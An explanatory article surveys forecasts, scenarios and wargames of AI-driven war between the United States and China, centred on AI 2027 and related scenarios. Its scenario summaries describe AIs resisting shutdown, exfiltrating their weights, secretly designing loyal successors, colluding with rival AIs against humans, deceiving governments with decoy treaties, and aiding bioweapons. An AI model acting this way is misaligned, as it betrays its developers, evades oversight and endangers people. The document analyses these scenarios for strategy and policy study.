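# Scenarios and Wargames of War Between AI-Empowered Powers

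## What the scenarios and games have in common

Since about 2018, researchers, defence institutes, governments and novelists have produced forecasts, games and stories about war between powers with advanced AI, usually the United States and China. These works range from a few lines of algebra to hundreds of pages, but most share a plot. Two powers race to build much more capable AI. One falls behind, and its leaders come to believe that the other will soon be too strong to resist. They can accept defeat, bargain while they still have leverage, or attack.

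The powers in these scenarios and games usually compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The race is urgent because it might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, each advance speeds up the next, and years of progress take months. Even a six-month lead could then grow into a decisive advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to impose terms on every rival. Without an intelligence explosion, the country that is behind could expect to catch up and would have much less reason to do anything drastic.

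The race depends on compute, the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run AI. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so theft is an obvious move for the side that is behind. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed role-play sessions in which theft was among the most common events. But a thief still needs chips to run the stolen model at scale, and chips are much harder to steal.

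Taiwan matters to the AI race because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. American AI companies depend on its factories in Taiwan, and China claims the island as its own territory. If Washington lost access to the factories, it would lose much of the chip supply behind its lead. Beijing would gain a great deal by capturing them intact. If China were losing the race, even their destruction might help it, provided this slowed the United States more than it hurt China. A war over Taiwan could therefore start because of the AI race, or start for much older reasons and still decide who wins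 it.

### Why the losing side might attack

A state attacks pre-emptively because it believes its rival is about to strike. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state attacks preventively because it expects its rival to be stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. Both examples come from *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by the American research institute RAND. A truly pre-emptive attack can legally count as self-defence, but a preventive one usually cannot.

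According to RAND, a state's decision to strike first depends on two variables, how certain the threat is and how much the state gains by going first. Political consequences also matter, even when the military gain is large. In October 1973, Israel had considerable military reasons to strike Egypt first but held back because of the political damage it expected.

A reason to attack also doesn't fully explain a war, because both sides lose something by fighting and so there ought to be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose one state has an 80% chance of winning a war over some prize, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 70% of the prize to the stronger state and 10% to the weaker. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 70% and 90% leaves both better off. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist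 Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational leaders fail to find such a split. One is that leaders hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

In 1939, for example, the Soviet Union demanded that Finland give up some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands were worth far less than a war. But the Finns believed that Stalin would use his improved position to press for more, and no promise of his could have persuaded them otherwise. They refused, and the two countries fought a destructive war that both had wished to avoid.

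Fearon concludes that a declining state may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear invasion. It will fight if the power it expects to lose is large enough compared with the harm it would suffer in a war. In the same way, a government leading the AI race could sincerely intend peace and still provoke an attack, because it cannot bind itself now to remain peaceful once it has superintelligence.

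Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the First World War; fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. He also describes how a rising state can remove the reason to attack it by handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. An agreement by the leader in AI to cap its own compute would do this, provided the other side could check it.

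*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of what it calls "pre-emptive" war. By RAND's definition, most such wars would be preventive, since the attacker would fear the rival's future strength rather than an imminent strike. The looser usage is common in writing about AI. Blurring the distinction matters less for the theory than for the law because, as Powell (2006) showed, the same basic mechanism operates in both kinds of attack.

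### Scenarios, forecasts and games

A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent story of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. Writing one is a way to check whether the events in it are consistent with each other. For example, if the losing side attacks in March, the writer has to work out whether its leaders knew by then that they were losing, and whether the other side's chips had arrived. A vague worry about "an AI arms race" doesn't include enough detail to check in this way.

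*Global-Change Scenarios*, a guide to the method from the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, recommends no more detail than informed readers need to find the story realistic. Scenarios usually come in sets, most often of three or four, so that readers can see a range of futures. The guide treats it as a fundamental error to read any one of them as a confident prediction. A scenario can be useful even when nobody knows how likely its events are. In a 1960s exercise about a Soviet invasion of Iran, one participant realised that the local supply of jet fuel for an American response was ten times larger than planners had thought, because Iranians cooked and heated their homes with kerosene, an acceptable substitute.

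A forecast states how likely something is, or when it will happen, in a way that events can prove wrong. One outcome is rarely enough to judge it. If a forecaster gives war a 10% chance and war comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or an unlikely event may have happened. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. If someone rates a hundred events at 70%, about seventy should happen. Wars between great powers are too rare for this kind of scoring. In an AI forecast that ends in war, the claims about earlier events are easier to score, such as the date by which AI will do most programming or the amount that companies will spend on data centres.

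Scenarios and forecasts pull against each other, because detail makes a story more convincing and less probable. Take a short story about an AI war with five steps. One power gains a clear lead. Its rival notices in time. The rival's leaders conclude that the lead will become decisive. The two sides fail to reach a deal that both trust. The rival attacks instead of giving in. Now suppose that each step has a 70% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

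0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%, although every single step was more likely than not. The answer also depends heavily on the guess. At 60% a step it falls to 8%, and at 90% it rises to 59%, which is a wide gap for numbers that nobody can measure well. Each extra detail that might turn out otherwise, such as the month, the target or the name of the leading company, lowers the figure further.

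Even if each story about war is unlikely, war itself may not be, because it can come by many routes. If there were six stories, no two of which could both come true, and each had a 5% chance, the chance that one of them happens would be 30%. But a detailed story about a war can't be more likely than the plain claim that there will be a war.

In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides in a conflict, and rules or umpires determine the results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s and describes a five-month game of a war between Germany and France that Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905. The Admiralty had planned to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, the crossing took 34 days, and the Germans had won before the British could organise a response. Britain reworked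 its mobilisation plans as a result.

Grierson had found a real weakness, but he had not measured the probability of any outcome. The handbook says a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, because players choose differently each time, chance affects the result, and no game repeats exactly. Playing many games on one subject is better than playing one, but it still leaves gaps. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that American officers had fought the war with Japan so often in the game room that nothing in the actual war surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

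A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which players in assigned roles respond to an unfolding situation. The American emergency agency FEMA, in its *Exercise Descriptions*, emphasizes joint problem-solving, with a facilitator who runs the session and introduces problems one at a time for the players to discuss. It reserves "game" for exercises with rules and, often, competing teams. AI researchers use the terms less strictly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "tabletop exercise" for a competitive game with teams, turns and budgets. They place it between the decision game, which takes an hour or two, and the full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and take a year to plan. In a tabletop exercise, a single facilitator often decides what happens when one team tries to sabotage another, so that person's beliefs about sabotage affect the result.

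### From nuclear games to AI games

The word "scenario" entered strategy from film and theatre in the 1940s and 1950s, when RAND Corporation staff borrowed it for the crisis sketches they gave to players. The strategist Herman Kahn, who published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960 and *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962, made the method famous. By 1962 he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*. Kahn used scenarios to trace, step by step, how an outcome might come about, and to mark the alternatives at each step that could stop or divert it, according to a short account by the reference publisher EBSCO. The technique began moving from nuclear planning into business in the late 1960s, a history that *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces through the archives. The oil company Shell became its best-known user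 after the 1973 oil crisis.

RAND also unintentionally tested how far a game's design determines its ending. In the mid-1950s two of its divisions each built a "Cold War Game", and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both from the archives. The mathematicians wanted their game to be a scientific instrument. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries with simplified economies of five commodities, and could see one another's boards. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance, and a country hit for the first time might lose 50% of its capital and 30% of its population. Players repeatedly used nuclear weapons. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied them both.

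The social scientists thought this design ridiculous. In their version, specialists on each country played its government, made their moves in secret through referees, and could try anything a referee found reasonable. A committee called "Nature" added famines, popular unrest and the deaths of important people. They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956, the last nearly full-time for a month. No one used a nuclear weapon. One participant, W. P. Davison, remembered "a sense of crushing responsibility".

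*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* credits the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. Realism may be the reason, but the games also differed in their players, rules and secrecy, and it is unclear from the records why the mathematicians' players were so quick to fire. It is safer to conclude that one institute, within about two years, got opposite results on the same subject by changing the game. The social scientists' design spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Reid Pauly later examined 26 games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in two. That is 8% of the games, but it does not measure the chance that a real crisis turns nuclear.

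Games about AI descend from this free-form tradition. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page at Oxford and Shahar Avin at Cambridge tried out an unstructured role-play on AI strategy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how it grew over the next two years into Intelligence Rising, a game in which states and technology companies race to develop transformative AI.

The evidence on AI and war now comes in several kinds, which deserve different sorts of trust. Written forecasts make dated claims, some of which can now be checked against events. The best known is a month-by-month account of an American race with China. Government and military foresight papers indicate what officials think is worth preparing for, and novels and films indicate what a wider public can picture. Strategists argue over whether rivals could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.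 Mathematical models show what follows from certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. In role-play games and defence wargames, people make the choices, within rules set by the games' designers. In the newest kind of crisis game, language models make the choices, and it is an open question how much those choices reveal about human governments.

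## AI 2027: a month-by-month race between the United States and China

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known of the written forecasts. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival month by month to the end of 2027, then more loosely to 2030 and beyond, and it has two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026, and the blogger Scott Alexander judged it right about most things so far in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote the new scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Alexander volunteered to make the text livelier.

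AI 2027 was written one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, and each later period was worked out from what came before until the story reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. AI 2027 says it was written without a particular ending in mind, and in the one it reached, AI wipes out humanity. A second ending was added to show how things might go better from much the same start. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

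AI 2027 is named for the year its authors thought the single most likely for AGI, but they were less sure of the date than the title suggests. Their median dates for an AI that outperforms the best programmers ranged from 2028 to 2030. Alexander suggests reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in compute and test scores. From 2027 on, the story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors think progress that year could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they describe. Nearly all the steps towards war fall in this less certain part.

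### The road to August 2027

Manuel, a reader who reposted the first half of AI 2027 on the Effective Altruism Forum, knew of no better-researched scenario of AGI risk. In that half, the US and Chinese governments go from rivalry to planning attacks in just over a year.

OpenBrain is the leading American AI company and DeepCent the leading Chinese one. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary of the Communist Party has always distrusted software companies, but he now starts to nationalise Chinese AI research and orders a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some in the Party talk of blockading or invading Taiwan. China's intelligence services expect only one chance to steal an OpenBrain model, so the leadership has to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one.

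In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return. But by then 40% of China's AI compute is at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both governments move forces around Taiwan.

By August the White House can see that AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research. Officials worry that a country six months behind might be defenceless against cyberattack, and they make two plans in case America's lead comes under threat. One is to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry. The other, a last resort, is a Pentagon plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres.

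China's leaders have more reason to worry. They have 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. AI makes DeepCent's research 10 times faster than people alone would, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind, American investigators have just caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain, and new export controls on chips will probably widen the gap. Doves in Beijing want to try another theft, while hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes over 80% of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

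At 25 times the normal speed, OpenBrain makes as much progress in algorithms in two months as people alone would make in 50 months, or over four years. In September its speed-up reaches 50, and two months of its progress would take people alone more than eight years. China could therefore stay exactly two months behind on the calendar while the gap in ability kept growing.

The compute shares give China another reason to fear waiting. OpenBrain has only twice as much compute as DeepCent because American companies are still competing with each other. If Washington merged them, OpenBrain would have 50% of the world's compute to DeepCent's 10%. China has already pooled almost all of its compute, so it couldn't respond the same way. This makes its position close to that of Fearon's declining state.

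The story splits into two endings in October. OpenBrain's safety researchers correctly suspect that Agent-4, which now runs much of the company's daily work, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues different goals from those its developers tried to train into it. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to carry on in one and to slow down in the other.

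### The race ending

If the committee carries on, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary realises that the United States may soon be able to overthrow his government, and he is also frightened by Chinese researchers' evidence that the AIs are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that they see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the race continues.

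In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. Chinese AIs make the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both countries build robot factories and stockpile drones, missiles and interceptors. Meanwhile Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

In 2029 the two countries' AIs propose ending the arms race by replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, meant to help both nations flourish. The governments agree, and international monitors watch the changeover. Consensus-1 is really a compromise between the two AIs, which had no wish to fight each other, and it inherits their goals. The two countries never go to war, but in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

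### The slowdown ending

If the committee slows down, OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 off and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could speed up research by a factor of 70, but the new model speeds it up by only about 20, so DeepCent catches up. To protect OpenBrain, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of its five closest American rivals and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute to 50%.

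In December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable. But OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and since AIs do all the research on both sides, brilliant Chinese engineers can no longer make up the difference. China, which was already preparing to invade Taiwan, wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers think they could verify an agreement, but the governments do nothing because neither wants to be seen giving in or trusts the technology to catch the other cheating.

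By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. OpenBrain's latest AI tells the President he can hold back and let China overtake the United States, race until he can crush China, or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear war, and China is already making vague threats. The President chooses to race because he thinks China may not fight and, if it does, the two sides can probably settle before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

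He never finds out whether he was right, because the Chinese AI changes sides. American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and Chinese leaders suspect a trick. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to the American AI, Safer-4. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources of space because its side is stronger, and that DeepCent-2 will get a few per cent extra for letting Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. They also write a decoy treaty for the public, which seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. A new AI will enforce the treaty on chips that can run nothing else. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

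Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. A bloodless coup topples the government, and elections follow. A world government then forms that carries the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the American public has won, since the committee in charge of Safer-4 might keep its power permanently.

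### Why neither ending is a war

Both endings avoid a war between the great powers for much the same reason. By 2028, AIs are advising both governments and steering the talks, and these AIs would rather divide the gains than fight over them. They can also enforce a bargain in a way human governments can't, by building a third AI that will hold both sides to it. This solves what Fearon calls the commitment problem. Once most of the chips in both countries run the new AI, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight much of its own infrastructure.

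The happier ending also requires the American AI to be loyal and the Chinese one to be disloyal. AI 2027 attributes this difference to OpenBrain's lead, which gave it time to work on safety, while DeepCent couldn't slow down without falling further behind. But if the loyalties were reversed, the same kind of bargain would hand the United States to China.

The slowdown ending also requires that Agent-4 not prevent the humans from stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* reports that a reader, Wei Dai, asked why an AI that handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity would not notice what was coming and fight back. Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection. He replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at corporate politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 knew. He added that readers who weren't persuaded could treat the point as an objection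 to the slowdown ending.

### "War, a deal, or effective surrender"

In a summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project concludes that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". By default, the leading country will build a decisive advantage in technology and weapons. Other countries will push for an agreement to prevent this. If they can't get one, they may go to war rather than, in effect, surrender.

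The two endings don't fit neatly into these categories. Both include a treaty, but in one both governments have unknowingly surrendered to the AIs, and in the other China has unknowingly surrendered to America. No one attacks in either ending.

The best explanation of why either side might attack is in Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post that gives his own views and not necessarily the team's. In his analogy, America will have nuclear weapons next year and Russia won't. Russia can surrender or try something desperate to destroy the American programme. America is also tempted to strike, because its advantage won't last. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in 1947 for this reason. If superintelligence brought an equally large advantage and America were going to have it three months before China, Chinese leaders would have to choose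 between giving up and doing something drastic, perhaps attacking American data centres. At best, Alexander thinks, both sides would see this coming and make a deal.

The nuclear case fits Alexander's argument less well than he suggests. America was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union neither surrendered nor attacked, and America let it build its own bomb. Alexander says that American leaders held back because they "weren't psychos", though he thinks the logic of striking is sound. He also points out that superintelligence might make it possible to change a rival's regime without bloodshed, which even decent leaders might attempt. A bigger difference is probably that Stalin could expect to catch up within years, while a country three months behind in an intelligence explosion could not.

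A fourth possibility is that no such explosion happens, nobody gains a decisive advantage, and the rivalry continues. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, gives reasons to think this is more likely than the scenario suggests. The reviewer expects AI research to run short of compute for experiments, so that superhuman programmers would make it between 20% and three times faster, rather than five times faster as the scenario's method assumes. The reviewer also doubts that better AI would overturn nuclear deterrence, but accepts that an arms race could start merely because people believe it might.

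The authors answered a similar objection about bottlenecks by endorsing a reply from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He agrees that compute could be a serious limit, but thinks that much better judgement about which experiments to run might make the same compute over 100 times more useful. Neither side can prove its view until AI systems exist that do research better than the best people.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that only one side in the story gets superhuman powers. Buterin is writing about people defending themselves against a hostile AI, but the point also applies to countries. If AI improved defences as fast as weapons, a state in second place would be in much less danger and have less reason to attack.

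### Why does China hold back?

AI 2027 explains the lack of a deal much better than the lack of a war. In the race ending, China's leader believes in November 2027 that the Americans may soon be able to remove him, and they have just refused his best offer. Alexander's argument predicts an attack at this point. The next chapter instead describes Agent-5's popularity in Washington and the cheerful mood over the holidays, and the plot leaves out what Beijing decided about Taiwan.

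In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders do consider war a month later. But pride and distrust, the reasons for doing nothing, explain why China wouldn't sign a treaty, not why it wouldn't attack. Failed talks ought to make an attack more likely. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought that if the AI race were Xi Jinping's main concern, he would invade Taiwan "tomorrow".

There are good reasons why he might not. Taking Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips but leave those already in American data centres running, and in August 2027 superintelligence is only about four months away. Bombing the data centres would mean war with a nuclear power. Chinese leaders might also be surer of the harm a war would do than that losing the AI race would destroy them. From 2028 they also take advice from an AI that prefers to bargain. Only this last reason matters much to the plot, and it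 comes too late to explain his restraint in 2027.

The lack of a war may have more to do with how the authors built the story. Another writer, Yitzi, used their scenario as the basis for *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The authors replied that this could happen. If each of three such shocks had a 30% chance, they said, none would get into their scenario, because each would probably not happen. But at least one of them probably would. If the three were independent, the chance would be

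1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.66,

or about two in three. The 30% is an illustration and not the authors' estimate. Still, a 30% chance of war over Taiwan would be one of the gravest risks in the world, and a story that takes the likeliest turn at each step would leave it out. The peaceful endings are therefore weak evidence that the authors expect peace.

### Objections to the geopolitics

Several readers thought that *AI 2027* underrated China. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms expected fiercer competition and a more formidable China. He doubted that China would clearly fall behind, or that it would have to "wake up" to the race. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained also thought that the scenario underestimated China's chance of catching up with or overtaking the United States.

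AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues in reply that the compute in a single project is what counts. It predicts that China will have 15% of the world's compute and put 10% of the world total into one national effort, while the leading American company will have 15–20%. It calls the American lead only "modest" but predicts that the intelligence explosion will magnify it. The AI Futures Project gave much the same answer to Harms's separate complaint that no single American company would stand out.

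These figures also assume that chips keep coming from Taiwan. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, describes a world war in which China takes the island, the American AI boom collapses and China leads the field by 2030. In the comments, one reader asked AI 2027's authors to revise their compute forecast, since the loss of Taiwan could leave the two countries about level. Neither would then have the lead that the slowdown ending relies on to make time for safety work. Another commenter expected a war to set AI back in both countries. AI 2027's authors don't reply there, but in their answer to Yitzi they accept that a war over Taiwan would delay everything.

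Inference Magazine's reviewer complains that the leaders in the story are far too relaxed about the strategic balance. When Agent-5 offers a decisive victory over China, the committee is "jubilant". The reviewer argues that real officials would be frightened, because a country that thinks its deterrent is about to fail is dangerous to everyone, and that both sides would want to check each other's capabilities and have their own checked. The reviewer also objects that other countries have only minor roles. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, but the summits achieve nothing.

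The reviewer is probably right about the mood, but leaders don't have to be jubilant to refuse a deal. In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, both governments are afraid and have something to gain from an agreement, but they fail to reach one because they don't trust each other. A reader who agreed with the review similarly commented that misunderstanding on both sides is the real danger.

*AI 2027* partly answers the charge of recklessness by stating that its authors don't endorse many of the choices in either branch, and that they were predicting what leaders would do, not advising them. The AI Futures Project published its advice in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends a deal between all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown"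 by the United States and China.

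## Other written forecasts of an AI race

*AI 2040* is one of several works that share most of *AI 2027*'s premises but end differently. Their authors expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and think the leading country could then gain a decisive advantage. They disagree about whether a large American lead or an enforced tie would better keep the peace.

### A lead large enough to prevent war

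Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before AI 2027. He thought AGI could well arrive by 2027, and that automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The main actors in his forecast are the Chinese Communist Party and the American government, and he expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

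Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He expected a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it destroyed Iraq's army and lost few soldiers. He thought this might hold even against a country with nuclear weapons. He therefore considered a close race the most dangerous case, because both sides would rush out new weapons and neither could stop to make its AI safe without risking defeat. A comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work. Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer to share the benefits with China and not interfere in its affairs if China gave up the race.

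He had little faith in a treaty between equals. Nuclear arms control could survive some cheating, because a few extra warheads hardly matter to a country that already faces thousands. With superintelligence, a short head start might be decisive, so both sides would be tempted to break the treaty. He also noted that his dates for AGI were close to when some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan, and he saw a real chance that the race would end during a world war.

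Aschenbrenner's argument works better for the period after America has secured its lead than for the years before. A Chinese government that sees the lead coming has the motive for preventive war that Fearon described, and its best time to attack is early. America would make its offer when China had the least to bargain with, and a much stronger America could break its promise. Aschenbrenner also wanted to protect American laboratories from theft, which would remove China's easiest way to catch up without fighting. Peace would then depend on Chinese leaders acting too late or deciding that an attack would fail.

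### A race in which the AIs are parties

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) follows the same timeline as AI 2027 but changes two of its main assumptions. In this scenario, OpenBrain has two American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind it, while China's DeepCent starts more than six months behind. Agent-4, OpenBrain's misaligned AI, resists being shut down.

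In October 2027 Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, and the stolen copy forms a secret alliance with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. The President then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. In November Agent-4 leaks its weights across the internet and offers its help to dozens of governments, telling them that America wants to dominate the world. Washington offers other countries a share of 15% of its AI compute if they let American inspectors into their data centres. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India and Iran, and start using Agent-4.

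Even with Agent-4's help, these countries expect to fall behind America because it has much more compute. On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. AI 2027 contains no preventive attack of this kind. Iran, the attacker here, has no hope of winning the race itself.

The misaligned AIs want the fighting to spread because much of their chance of taking over the world, which they put at only 10%, depends on turning humans against each other. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3, the loyal AI that Elaris built, advises them to make a deal instead, because the AIs behind the threats don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but doesn't attack further.

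The AIs then negotiate directly. DeepCent's AI gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to hold for America and its allies. This looks like a very bad bargain for the stronger side. If America and Elara-3 had a 90% chance of winning a war, then on the arithmetic of Fearon's model they should settle for a quarter of the prize only if fighting would cost them at least

0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65,

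or 65% of everything at stake. But Agent-4 has been helping terrorists to make biological weapons, so a war could kill enormous numbers of people. Elara-3 cares about those deaths and the other two AIs do not, which gives them leverage. The humans also keep Earth.

A public arms control treaty accompanies the secret bargain. For the first few months, it requires the signatories to shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute, because there are not yet enough chips that can run only the new AI that will enforce the treaty.

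The author says that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. He was surprised that his ending so closely resembled AI 2027's slowdown ending. But he had borrowed the idea of a treaty-enforcing AI from AI 2027, and he couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination. The two scenarios come from the same circle and end in the same kind of treaty, so they shouldn't count as independent forecasts of peace. Kokotajlo thought the move from crisis to treaty was a little too fast and too optimistic, though he had often seen similar things happen in tabletop exercises.

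### A deal to delay superintelligence

The AI Futures Project offers *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, and its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario has American leaders make only good choices, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when it benefits them. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so his account is not independent.

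In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner proposes joint regulation to China. Chinese leaders agree partly because they too fear losing control of AI, and partly because they are losing the race and an enforced tie would improve their position.

Neither side trusts the other, so the deal depends on counting chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can follow each new chip to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The authors estimate that a search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors check the monitoring equipment. This equipment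 would take a year or two to get ready and cost billions of dollars at first, then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. AI companies also have to publish their research, which makes it harder to hide a breakthrough.

If China used the missing 1.5% for a secret project, the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the legal AIs for its research, because monitors watch what people do with them. The team's modelling gives such a project about a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040, according to a reply to a reader of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The reply also gives about a 50% chance that the deal will have dissolved or badly weakened by 2040.

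A deal that collapsed after several years could be worse than no deal, because both countries would start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Plan A therefore requires each country to put its new data centres where its rival can destroy them. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, or each might give the other a remote kill switch. If the deal fails, each destroys the other's new computers and both return to roughly where they started, ideally without anyone being killed. This is a practical answer to Fearon's commitment problem, because a country that grows stronger under the deal does so with computers its rival can destroy.

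Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres could also create a new reason to strike first. If one side thought it could wreck its rival's computers and save its own, both would be nervous in a crisis. Host countries might also object. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters welcoming thousands of Chinese data centres put there because Canada is an easy target.

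Chips aren't the only thing the two countries have to balance. Plan A's economies grow so fast that a modest difference in growth soon becomes a military threat. Alexander gives the example of America growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years America would have gained on China by a factor of

(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

The two governments therefore cap growth as well and confine the fastest of it to zones that both can inspect.

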